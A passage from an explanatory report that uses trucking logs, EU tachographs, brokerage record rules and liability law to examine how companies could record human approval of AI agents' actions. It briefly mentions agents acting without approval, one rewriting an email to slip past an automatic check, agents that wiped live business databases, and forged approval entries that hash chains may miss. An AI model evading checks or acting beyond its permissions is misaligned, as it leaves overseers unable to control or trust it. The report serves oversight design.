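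The device detects when the truck is moving and automatically records that time as driving. The driver still enters the rest, such as time spent loading, resting or off duty, and can mark a trip as personal use, which does not count towards the limits. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* cites moving freight on trips marked as personal use as an example of an "old-school" false log. The device has not ended this kind of falsification because engine data does not show why the truck is moving.

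At an inspection, the device transfers a standard file, and software lists possible violations for the inspector. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates the industry, uses digital certificates to confirm which vendor's device sent the file and to detect tampering (FMCSA, *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress*, 2023). The certificates cannot show that the vendor's records were accurate before the transfer, just as the hash chain in the Hearsay experiment could not show that Aider's log was true.

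FMCSA keeps the log file only if the inspector finds a violation. If the carrier (the trucking company) alters a log after a clean inspection, the agency has no copy to reveal the change. Under the 2015 rule behind the mandate, a carrier also need not keep more than eight supporting documents, such as fuel receipts, for each driver's day. This reduces paperwork, as FMCSA says, but a fuel receipt is also an independent record of where the truck was.

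### Movement with nobody logged in

A driver who has used up the 11 hours could log out and keep driving. If a truck moves with nobody logged in, eCFR's *Non-authenticated driver logs* requires the device to immediately assign the movement to an account labelled "Unidentified Driver".

Suppose a truck travels from 21:40 to 23:10 without a logged-in driver:

1. The device records the 90 minutes under the unidentified account.
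2. When a driver next logs in, the device displays the unassigned time. She must accept it as hers or state that it isn't.
3. If she rejects it, the carrier must either assign it to the right driver or add a note explaining why it has none. A mechanic's test drive would be an innocent explanation.
4. The carrier must keep the unidentified record for at least six months and make it available to safety officials, according to guidance from FMCSA (2017).

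If the driver accepts the time, the device creates new entries under her name but keeps the originals, marked as inactive (FMCSA, 2022). Some entries still stay with the unidentified account, such as the records of the device powering up or shutting down, which nobody can edit, according to a separate answer from FMCSA (2022).

Unidentified driving is the closest parallel to an agent that acts with no approver on record. Most agent logs show a missing approval only as a gap, but the truck's device records driving with no identified driver as an entry that the carrier must account for. If the online shop's payment system cannot reject large refunds that lack a grant, it could instead create an "unidentified approver" entry for each one, and a manager would have to explain it.

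The second step would need to change, however. A driver can properly claim the 90 minutes the next morning because the log only has to show who drove, but a supervisor who claims the log entry for a refund the next morning is too late to sign off on it. The shop would therefore have to keep the original entry, as the trucking rules require, so that an investigator could see that the claim came late.

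If a driver uses a colleague's login, the driving appears as a normal record under the colleague's name and not in the unidentified account. A dishonest carrier could also assign unexplained time to a driver with hours to spare, if that driver agreed.

### What happened to violations and crashes

The most careful evidence on results comes from *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021). It covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

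Many of the largest carriers had installed logging devices years before the mandate, so it changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group. They compared the change in that group's results with the change at smaller carriers, which were more likely to have waited until the law required the devices. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national rise in freight. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the mandate, which nobody can check directly.

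Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of driving-hours rules after the electronic logging mandate. They also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers, and may have risen. In 2015, the US Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

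The same researchers gave a simpler breakdown by carrier size in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier article for the logistics trade. Its figures compare similar periods in 2017 and 2018, except for the hours violations, which run from before the mandate to strict enforcement after 1 April 2018:

| Measure | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with 2–6 trucks | Large carriers |
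|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Fell from 10.6% to 6.0% | Fell | Almost no change |
| Average weekly crashes | Rose 11.6% | Rose by a similar amount | Slight fall, not statistically significant |
| Average weekly unsafe-driving violations | Rose from 248 to 356 | Rose 18.6% | Rose 6.5% |

Scott and his co-authors think that drivers who could no longer hide extra hours drove faster to cover the same distance. Criminologists call this offence displacement, meaning that people who are watched more closely in one respect break a different rule instead. The explanation is plausible because these drivers lost income when they lost hours. Judging an agent's supervision by its approval log carries a similar risk. If a shop checks only whether supervisors approved the large refunds, they can meet that requirement by approving faster and reading less.

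An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputed the finding on speeding, but not the findings on crashes. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after it and found a large fall in speeding violations across the industry. He credited the tracking systems that carriers often buy with their logging devices, which let managers see a truck's speed. But an industry-wide total can fall while violations at small carriers rise, and the mandate already applied for more than three months of his "before" period.

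FMCSA's own figures also show better compliance. The share of driver inspections that cited an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to about 0.77% in December 2021. Both percentages are far below the 10.6% for owner-operators, partly because they cover all carriers and partly because FMCSA counted only breaches of the daily and weekly limits, while the researchers also counted false and missing logs. Neither measure includes false logs that inspectors failed to detect, so some of the improvement could reflect better falsification. However, the fall at small carriers was so sudden that this is unlikely to explain most of it.

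Even by the researchers' measure, violations at owner-operators levelled off at 5% to 6% of inspections. The article suggests that inspections are too rare to deter everyone, and an accurate log has little effect on a driver who doesn't expect anyone to read it.

Later evidence has not settled whether the mandate made roads safer. FMCSA told Congress in 2023 that the mandate's effect was difficult to isolate from those of new hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a national drug-testing database. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* also reported that the government could not confirm a safety benefit. The American Trucking Associations, which speaks for large carriers, defends the mandate, while the owner-operators' association disputes that it improves safety, according to FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work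 hours*.

Log violations may still help identify dangerous companies. Fleets cited for tampering with logging devices have a 56% higher crash rate, according to a forthcoming study described in FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026). The tampering itself may not cause the crashes, since a company that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes.

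### Falsified logs and the companies that sell the devices

Inspectors recorded 58,382 violations for false logs in 2025, making them the second most common driver violation, according to Land Line (2026). Some of these drivers had only entered the wrong status, while the company that supplied the device had helped others falsify their logs.

A vendor's technical staff can often access the stored logs. A critic quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking describes staff who "reset" or alter logs on request, so that a dispatcher can push a driver past the legal limit and still have a record that shows no violation. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a driver sat in a parked truck with the head of FMCSA and demonstrated how a vendor can do this. The device's connection to the engine doesn't prevent such changes, because someone can alter the record after the device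 has correctly logged the truck's movement.

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, a body of enforcement agencies and industry members, sets the criteria for ordering a driver off the road. Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA’s annual Roadcheck blitz* (2026) reports that from 1 April 2026 the criteria included false logs caused by tampering with the electronic logging device. A new code distinguishes logs fabricated remotely from ordinary false entries.

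The alliance then made tampering the focus of its three-day inspection campaign in May. Inspectors checked 53,271 drivers and ordered 266 off the road for false records, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026). They issued another 146 orders for tampering, or about one for every 365 drivers checked. The true rate of tampering could be much higher. Overdrive found that inspectors had mixed success in recognising sophisticated tampering, and the alliance had announced the dates and focus in February, which gave carriers time to prepare.

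eCFR's *Motor carrier responsibilities* requires carriers to use only devices on FMCSA's registered list. For years, vendors could get a device listed by certifying themselves that it met the rules. FMCSA did not first test the hardware, validate the software or otherwise verify the vendor's claims, according to a consultant cited by Heavy Duty Trucking. If the agency removed a device from the list, the vendor could fairly easily register it again.

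FMCSA announced a new vetting process for electronic logging devices (ELDs) on 1 December 2025. According to CDLLife, the agency starts by reviewing contact details, technical specifications and images of the device, then compares the application with earlier ones and with revoked products. These checks should make it harder for a banned vendor to return under another name, but they would not reveal whether a vendor's staff can rewrite a stored log. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* noted that the agency gave no timeline.

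Removals from FMCSA's list of registered devices have increased sharply. The agency had removed 25 devices in 2025 by the time it announced the new process, and it removed 12 more on 20 May 2026 (FMCSA, 2026). *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that it removed 133 in November, the most at one time. *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (FleetOwner, 2026) gives a lower total and reports that the vendors had failed to meet registration requirements. The number of removals therefore doesn't show how many devices people used to falsify logs. Carriers have 60 days to replace a revoked device, and drivers who keep using one after that risk an order to stop driving.

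Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports that researchers warn dozens of registered devices may be built on the same software platforms. A carrier that replaces a revoked device with another brand could therefore get the same software and the same weakness.

In November 2026, the American Trucking Associations proposed independent certification of electronic logging devices, better fraud detection and closer oversight of vendors (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). In Canada, approved third parties already verify the devices. Whether to require independent certification will also become a question for AI agents, since the EU AI Act lets most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. An outside assessor could test whether a harness logs refused actions, or whether the vendor's staff can edit an approval. Without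 such a test, customers must rely on the vendor's assurance, as carriers did for years.

### The sealed tachograph in Europe

The European Union relies much less on vendors' promises. Its trucks carry a tachograph, a recorder that receives encrypted signals from a motion sensor, usually on the gearbox. A national authority must approve each model before sale. Authorised workshops install the equipment, seal it and inspect it at least every two years. Each driver inserts a personal card issued by a public authority. If the truck moves without a valid card, the tachograph records an event, the European equivalent of unidentified driving.

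The newer "smart" models also record the truck's position by satellite at certain points. An inspector can compare those positions with the distance recorded by the motion sensor, so a false sensor signal no longer makes the whole record false.

Drivers and carriers still cheat. Some interfere with the sensor so that the log shows rest while the truck is moving, and some use another person's card. The seals make physical interference easier to notice, but they don't reveal a borrowed card. As with a supervisor's shared password, the log then attributes one person's actions to another.

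Roadside checks cannot directly measure how common manipulation is in either system, because inspectors count only what they detect. A rise in detected cases may mean that more drivers are cheating or that inspectors have become better at detecting it. To estimate the real rate, investigators would have to choose trucks at random and examine each one thoroughly enough to find hidden devices and altered software, which takes far longer than reading a log.

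### The privacy objection and the courts

Many drivers regard the device as an insult. Karen Levy, who interviewed drivers for a book on trucking surveillance, says in Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers* that they take it to mean the authorities don't trust them to tell the truth. Many also told her that the industry's real problems are low pay and long unpaid waits at warehouses. On this view, the mandate monitors drivers' compliance with limits that their working conditions push them to break.

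Another objection is that the mandate helps employers monitor drivers. The government requires only a log of hours, but vendors sell devices that do much more. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that once carriers had to buy the hardware, the mandate became a base for much wider corporate surveillance. FMCSA replies that the devices also protect drivers, because a dispatcher cannot easily pressure someone to drive over the limit when the log would expose it. The same device can have both effects, since an accurate log gives a tired driver a reason to refuse a trip even if the employer can use a live feed of the truck's speed and location to apply pressure in new ways.

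In 2011 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit struck down an earlier, narrower rule on logging devices because FMCSA had not adequately considered whether carriers would use the devices to harass drivers. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), which created the present mandate, includes measures against harassment.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association challenged that rule too, arguing that it imposed an unreasonable search in violation of the Fourth Amendment. The same court rejected the challenge in October 2016, holding that even if the mandate amounted to a search, it was reasonable under an exception for closely regulated industries such as trucking. The court also rejected the association's argument that the law required automatic recording, which these devices don't fully provide because drivers still enter part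 of their status by hand.

The ruling may not extend far beyond trucking. An online shop is not a closely regulated business in this sense, so a US law that gave officials routine access to supervisors' approval logs would need a different justification. Lawmakers could also copy the limits on trucking data. A statute allows the government to use information from the devices only to enforce motor carrier safety and related rules. The drawback of such limits is that FMCSA discards the files from clean inspections, which investigators could otherwise use to detect later changes.

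### One engine, many channels

The trucking system works as well as it does because a driver cannot move freight without moving the truck. One sensor therefore records nearly all driving, and only the driver's identity remains to be established. An AI agent, by contrast, can send an email, issue a refund, change a file or open a website, and each route leaves traces in a different system. A payment log would record every refund but miss an email that promised one. To match the coverage of the truck's device, an organisation would need a gateway like the one in the email example for each of these routes.

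Software can add up a trucker's driving time and compare it with the 11-hour limit, so an accurate record of movement and identity is enough to find most violations. But a record of only an AI agent's actions doesn't show whether someone approved them, because an approval is a separate event.

Human approvals of an AI agent's actions are more like the entries truck drivers still make by hand than the data logged automatically from the engine. An inspector who doubts that a driver was off duty while the truck was parked at a warehouse can't tell from the engine data, and looks for a delivery receipt with a time on it.

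## Missing records in brokerage firms and in court

US brokerage firms must record some approvals, which truck drivers' logs do not contain. If a firm loses a required record, regulators can fine it without proving what the record contained. Civil courts have a harder problem because they must decide who wins without the missing evidence. In US federal courts, the loss usually hurts whoever needed the record, unless the other side destroyed it deliberately. A new EU directive is stricter with defendants that withhold evidence, but it does not cover money that an agent paid out without approval.

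### How brokers must store records

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists the records that a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, must preserve. The rule's text in eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires firms to keep all communications relating to their "business as such", along with "any approvals thereof", for at least three years. If a manager approves a customer letter by email, the firm must keep both the email and the letter.

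Brokerage firms that kept electronic records used to have to put them in write-once storage. In October 2022, the SEC adopted an amendment that lets firms use an audit trail instead, according to its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). The trail must include every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, with enough information to recreate the original record. Under either option, if a manager later changed "declined" to "approved", the original entry should still be recoverable.

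Brokers previously had to engage a third party that could download their records for regulators, but the amendment lets one of the firm's own executives take on that duty. The rule does not require an outside checkpoint like the ones the Agent Flight Recorder publishes, so regulators still depend on the firm to run its archive honestly.

Rule 17a-4 deals with completeness only inside the archive, which must automatically verify that its processes for storing records are complete and accurate. That check might reveal that the archive dropped a message it had received, but not that an employee sent one from a private phone.

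Drafts are another gap. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) points out that the audit trail applies only to final records that the rules require. If an agent rewrote an email twice to get it past an automatic check, the earlier versions might leave no trace. But the firm would probably have to keep any version that the agent sent to a manager for review, because internal communications count as records too.

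### The approver's name as a required entry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, goes further than the SEC. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a registered principal (a manager qualified to supervise) to approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. A retail communication is a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must record the name of any principal who approved the communication, the approval date and the date of first use.

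If no principal approved the message before its first use, the record must name the person who prepared or distributed it. Most agent logs, by contrast, can leave the approver blank without naming anyone else.

The rule requires dates but not times. If a principal approved a newsletter on 3 March and the firm sent it the same day, the record cannot show which happened first. This hardly matters for monthly marketing material, but an agent can act within seconds of a request, so dates alone would rarely show whether approval came before the action.

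Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA at least ten business days before using them, and each filing must name the principal who approved the message and give the date of approval. FINRA therefore has its own record of the sign-off before the message is used, and a firm could not invent the approval afterwards without contradicting that record. A ten-day wait is practical for marketing material but not for a shop's refunds. For refunds, software could send a copy of each approval to an outside custodian before the payment system released the money.

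Much of a broker's correspondence is exempt from the approval rule. Firms must supervise and review messages to 25 or fewer retail investors, but a principal does not have to approve each one in advance.

### Penalties for messages outside the archive

From December 2021 to January 2025, the SEC penalised firms whose staff had discussed business in "off-channel communications", meaning texts and messages on apps such as WhatsApp that the firms' archives did not capture. The first case was against JPMorgan Chase, which paid $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025). The SEC counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, in a release reproduced as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The average was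 about $24 million per action, though the last group of settlements ranged from $600,000 to $12 million.

No one could have found these gaps by searching the archives, which had never received the messages. In announcing the JPMorgan settlement, the SEC said the bank had often failed to search employees' personal devices when answering subpoenas in other investigations. In later cases against sixteen Wall Street firms in 2022, the firms collected messages from the phones of a sample of their bankers and traders. The phones served as the independent record, much as the mail gateway did in the email example. The sample was enough for investigators to establish the violations because it showed that the archives were incomplete.

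The SEC also did not have to prove that the messages concealed anything. SIFMA, a trade association for the firms that pay these penalties, complained of a "strict liability-style approach" to missing records, according to Gibson Dunn. Under strict liability, a firm can commit a violation without intent or carelessness.

FINRA has also penalised accidental losses. In October 2025 it fined Ally Invest $850,000 after technical errors lost more than 22 million of the firm's electronic communications, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. Without them, the firm could not respond fully to requests for documents. The fine comes to less than four cents a message. A fine at that rate is large only when many records are lost, so it would do little to discourage a firm from losing one damaging hour of a log.

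### The SEC's change of course

The SEC's current leadership regards the campaign as a mistake. In October 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, called it "not the way a regulator should act", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025). Nicodemus (2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers in March 2026 that the agency would no longer prioritise cases only about off-channel messages. The April 2026 release stated that the 95 actions had identified no direct harm to investors and had misallocated the agency's resources.

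Radical Compliance argues that the SEC's criticism misses the point, because the missing messages were a failure of accountability and not a technicality. This argument has some merit. An investigator who lacks the messages often cannot find out whether they would have shown harm, so the absence of proven harm is weak evidence that there was none. The SEC's criticism is stronger on resources, since an agency that spends years on texting cases has less time to pursue fraud.

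The rules have stayed the same while enforcement has changed. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) notes that the SEC refused to reopen old settlements even for firms that considered their penalties disproportionate, citing its interest in finality. The SEC also continued to press a records charge against the broker-dealer Arete Wealth Management, which argued that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois observed that "the rules say what they say", rejected Arete's argument and refused to dismiss the charge.

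In the same ruling, made at an early stage of the case, the judge found the missing records enough to support a record-keeping charge but not to establish fraud. The SEC had accused two of Arete's former representatives of securities fraud, partly on the theory that they used text messages to hide what they were doing. The judge dismissed that theory but allowed the charge that they had helped the firm break its record-keeping duty. Because the representatives knew of Arete's policy against texting, the judge inferred that they knew the firm would not retain the messages.

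The SEC has also put two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the rule's "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Meanwhile, FINRA fined another broker-dealer $750,000 in January 2026 over off-channel messages. A broker that stopped archiving its staff's texts because the SEC had lost interest would take a considerable risk, since a later commission could resume the cases.

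### Brokers' records of AI agents

*GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks to investors and firms. It suggests that firms consider where to have a person oversee an agent and how to track its actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompt and output logs and recording which model version was used. None of this is mandatory. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes the kinds of agents FINRA staff have found firms exploring, including some that execute trades, and states that it creates no new requirements.

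Neither FINRA nor the SEC had rules specifically on keeping AI records as of August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Their existing rules apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. For example, if an agent writes a newsletter that recommends a share to 500 customers, FINRA Rule 2210 requires a principal to approve it before it is sent and the firm to record who approved it. Rule 2210 does not cover payments, so a requirement to approve an agent's payment would have to come from another rule or from the firm's own policy.

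Lawyers disagree about how much of an agent's log is a required record. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) compares the precedents of internet searches, which firms have not historically had to keep, and internal communications, which they must keep. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* argues that prompts and outputs are communications. An agent's request for a supervisor's approval seems much closer to an internal message than to a search, and the supervisor's answer would be an approval in the ordinary sense. The harness's record of a tool call is harder to classify because nobody is communicating. Until regulators settle this, Duane Morris considers it safer for firms to keep business use on approved platforms that log everything.

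### Lost data in US federal courts

A regulator can treat a missing record as a violation in its own right. A civil court has to decide how the missing record affects somebody else's claim. For electronic data, US federal courts follow Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which has had its present form since 2015. A judge works through it in order:

1. Was a lawsuit under way or foreseeable when the data disappeared? If not, the party had no duty under this rule to keep them.
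2. Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to preserve the data?
3. Is it impossible to restore the data or obtain them from another source?
4. If all three answers are yes, did the loss harm the other side's case? The judge may then order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? Only then may the judge presume that the data were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

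Before 2015, some federal courts allowed juries to draw the harsher inference from mere negligence. The committee that drafted the current rule rejected this in its official notes. It reasoned that people who destroy evidence to keep it out of court probably expect it to hurt them, whereas data lost through carelessness might have helped either side. Zhao and colleagues apply the same logic when they return "undecidable" for a missing log.

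The committee also said that breaking a separate legal duty to keep records does not by itself prove that a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit. A broker could therefore violate Rule 17a-4, or a recruitment vendor could violate the EU AI Act's six-month minimum, without entitling an opponent in a US court to any presumption about what the lost log contained.

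Rule 37(e) applies to data that a party had and lost. If a harness never recorded approvals, no approval data was lost, so a company with no approval log faces less risk under the rule than one that kept a log and deleted it. The other side can still argue that a careful company would have kept a log, but this is an ordinary argument about the evidence, and the jury may reject it.

### Withheld evidence under EU product liability law

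The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Software counts as a product, so the vendor of an AI agent can be liable as its manufacturer.

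Normally the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 9, once the claimant has shown enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must, on request, disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the defendant does not, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption, but the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything. In this respect the directive is much stricter than Rule 37(e).

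The outcome is less clear when the evidence no longer exists. A vendor that no longer has a log could argue that the log is not at its disposal, so it has not failed to disclose anything. A claimant could answer that a vendor should not benefit from its own deletion. The directive's wording favours the vendor, but national courts have not ruled on the point and may apply their own doctrines about destroyed evidence.

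A second presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation when EU or national law requires them. A high-risk agent built without the logging required by Article 12 of the AI Act could therefore count as defective, but only once Article 12 applies, in December 2027 or later. The directive is less clear about logs that were kept and then lost.

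These presumptions concern only the defect. The claimant must still prove that the defect caused the damage, although the court must presume causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. The court can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

In disputes over sign-off, the directive is limited mainly by the kinds of harm it covers. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The recitals exclude purely financial loss and discrimination, so the rejection of a job applicant would not qualify. A person could claim if an agent wiped their family photographs, but the live databases that PocketOS and Jason Lemkin's project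 lost would not qualify because they held business data.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the harm that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, and both companies and individuals could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

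Article 3 of the proposal would have let courts order providers and users (roughly what the AI Act now calls deployers) of high-risk AI systems to disclose or preserve evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have had to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Article 4 would then have helped the claimant link that breach to the AI system's output. The breaches listed in Article 4 included a user's failure to follow the system's instructions for use.

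This would have mattered to the rejected applicant in the earlier example, because the vendor's instructions required a recruiter to approve each batch. She could have asked a court to order the employer to hand over its approval records. If the employer refused, the court would have had to presume that the employer had ignored the instruction unless it proved otherwise. But the proposal also covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal. An employer that had lawfully deleted its log before any order could have given the same reply as the product vendor.

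### One payment and a missing hour

Suppose a property manager uses an AI agent to pay bills from clients' money, and its contracts promise that an employee will approve every payment above $5,000. The agent receives a fake invoice and pays a fraudster $90,000 that belongs to a landlord. The bank's record puts the payment at 14:20, but the company's single log of payments and approvals is missing the hour from 14:00 to 15:00. Nobody approved the payment, but the landlord cannot know that.

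Unlike an auditor, a court can't leave the matter undecided, so it relies on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. In an ordinary US civil claim, the landlord must show that the company more likely than not broke its promise. She can do this without the log. If only three employees could approve payments and all three testify that they never saw this one, she will probably win. If one of them says "I think I approved that", she may lose, even though an intact log would have proved her right.

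Whether Rule 37(e) helps her depends on how the hour disappeared:

- **A storage fault erased it on Wednesday, before anyone noticed the payment.** The company had no reason to expect a lawsuit, so the rule offers her nothing.
- **She complained on Friday, and a scheduled deletion erased it a month later because nobody paused the schedule.** The company probably failed to take reasonable steps. The judge can let her tell the jury about the deletion but cannot instruct the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable.
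- **An administrator deleted it after her complaint to protect the company.** The judge can presume that it was unfavourable or even decide the case for her, provided she can prove the intent.

The EU rules would not help her at all with this payment, and a regulator's fine would not return her money:

| Rule | Does it cover this payment? | Who bears the uncertainty if the loss was accidental? |
|---|---|---|
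| Broker record rules | Only if the company were a broker-dealer and the lost entries were required records | The firm risks a fine, but the fine does not settle the client's claim |
| Rule 37(e) | Yes, if she sues in federal court | Mostly the landlord |
| Product Liability Directive | No: the loss is purely financial, and the company used the agent but did not make it | The landlord, under ordinary national law |
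| AI Liability Directive, had it passed | Its disclosure rules would not: paying bills is not a high-risk use | The landlord, under ordinary national law |

The landlord's position would be better if she could shift the burden of proof itself, as some payment laws allow consumers to do. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank that wants to hold a consumer liable for a disputed electronic transfer must prove that the transfer was authorised or that other conditions for liability are met. EU payment law also puts the burden on the payment company, and a record showing use of the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. These laws concern the account holder's consent rather than a supervisor's sign-off, so they would not settle the property manager's dispute. But they show that legislators have been willing to make the party that keeps the records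 prove an approval.

### Should silence count as a violation?

The main argument for treating a missing record as a missing approval is that a company could otherwise save money by losing the record. Suppose the property manager knows that its log contains no approval. If it keeps the log, it will have to repay $90,000. If the log disappears and the landlord then has a 40% chance of winning, the expected cost falls by $54,000, to $36,000. Rule 37(e) is meant to remove that saving for a company that deletes the log on purpose, but proving intent may require evidence that the company also controls. Its staff can call a deliberate deletion a storage fault, and an outsider often cannot tell the difference.

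The company can also prevent the loss far more easily than the landlord can, because it chooses the harness, the retention period and the backup. The landlord controls none of these and may not even have known that an agent was paying her bills.

However, a blanket rule would sometimes punish companies whose employees had approved everything properly. If a flood destroyed a month of approval records, the law would treat the company as having broken its promise for every payment that month. That may be acceptable when the result is a fine for poor record-keeping, but it is much harder to defend when the result is a finding that somebody acted without permission, particularly if an employee could lose a job or a licence over it.

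Strict rules also encourage companies to keep too much. In *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements*, SIFMA complains of the effort of storing and reviewing "vast quantities of low-value data". SIFMA has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable, and for agents' logs the excess would include personal data that privacy law requires companies to delete. Uyeda and his fellow commissioner Hester Peirce raised a related objection in 2024, when they dissented from a case against the investment bank Qatalyst. They doubted that firms could comply, given that Qatalyst had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years.

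If a missing approval automatically loses the case, a company that finds a gap has a strong reason to fill it with a false entry, a risk that applies especially to agents. The Hearsay experiment suggests that neither readers nor a hash chain would reliably expose such an entry. A harsh rule for missing entries would therefore need to come with independent records, or companies might forge entries instead of leaving honest gaps.

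A narrower presumption would avoid most of these problems. It would apply only when an independent record proves that the agent acted and a law, contract or policy required someone to approve that action. The company would then have to prove the approval, using the log or other evidence such as the authorization server's records or the employee's testimony. In the example, the bank's record and the contract would be enough to shift the burden. If the flood had destroyed the log, the employee who approved the payment could still testify to that, and the court could believe her. A company that had never logged approvals would face the same burden as one that had lost its log, so it would gain nothing by leaving the approval field out.

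This would still produce some wrong results. If an employee who approved a payment by telephone had left the company or forgotten the call, the company would have to pay for a breach that never happened. The company could have avoided that by recording the call, whereas the landlord could have done nothing to preserve the log.
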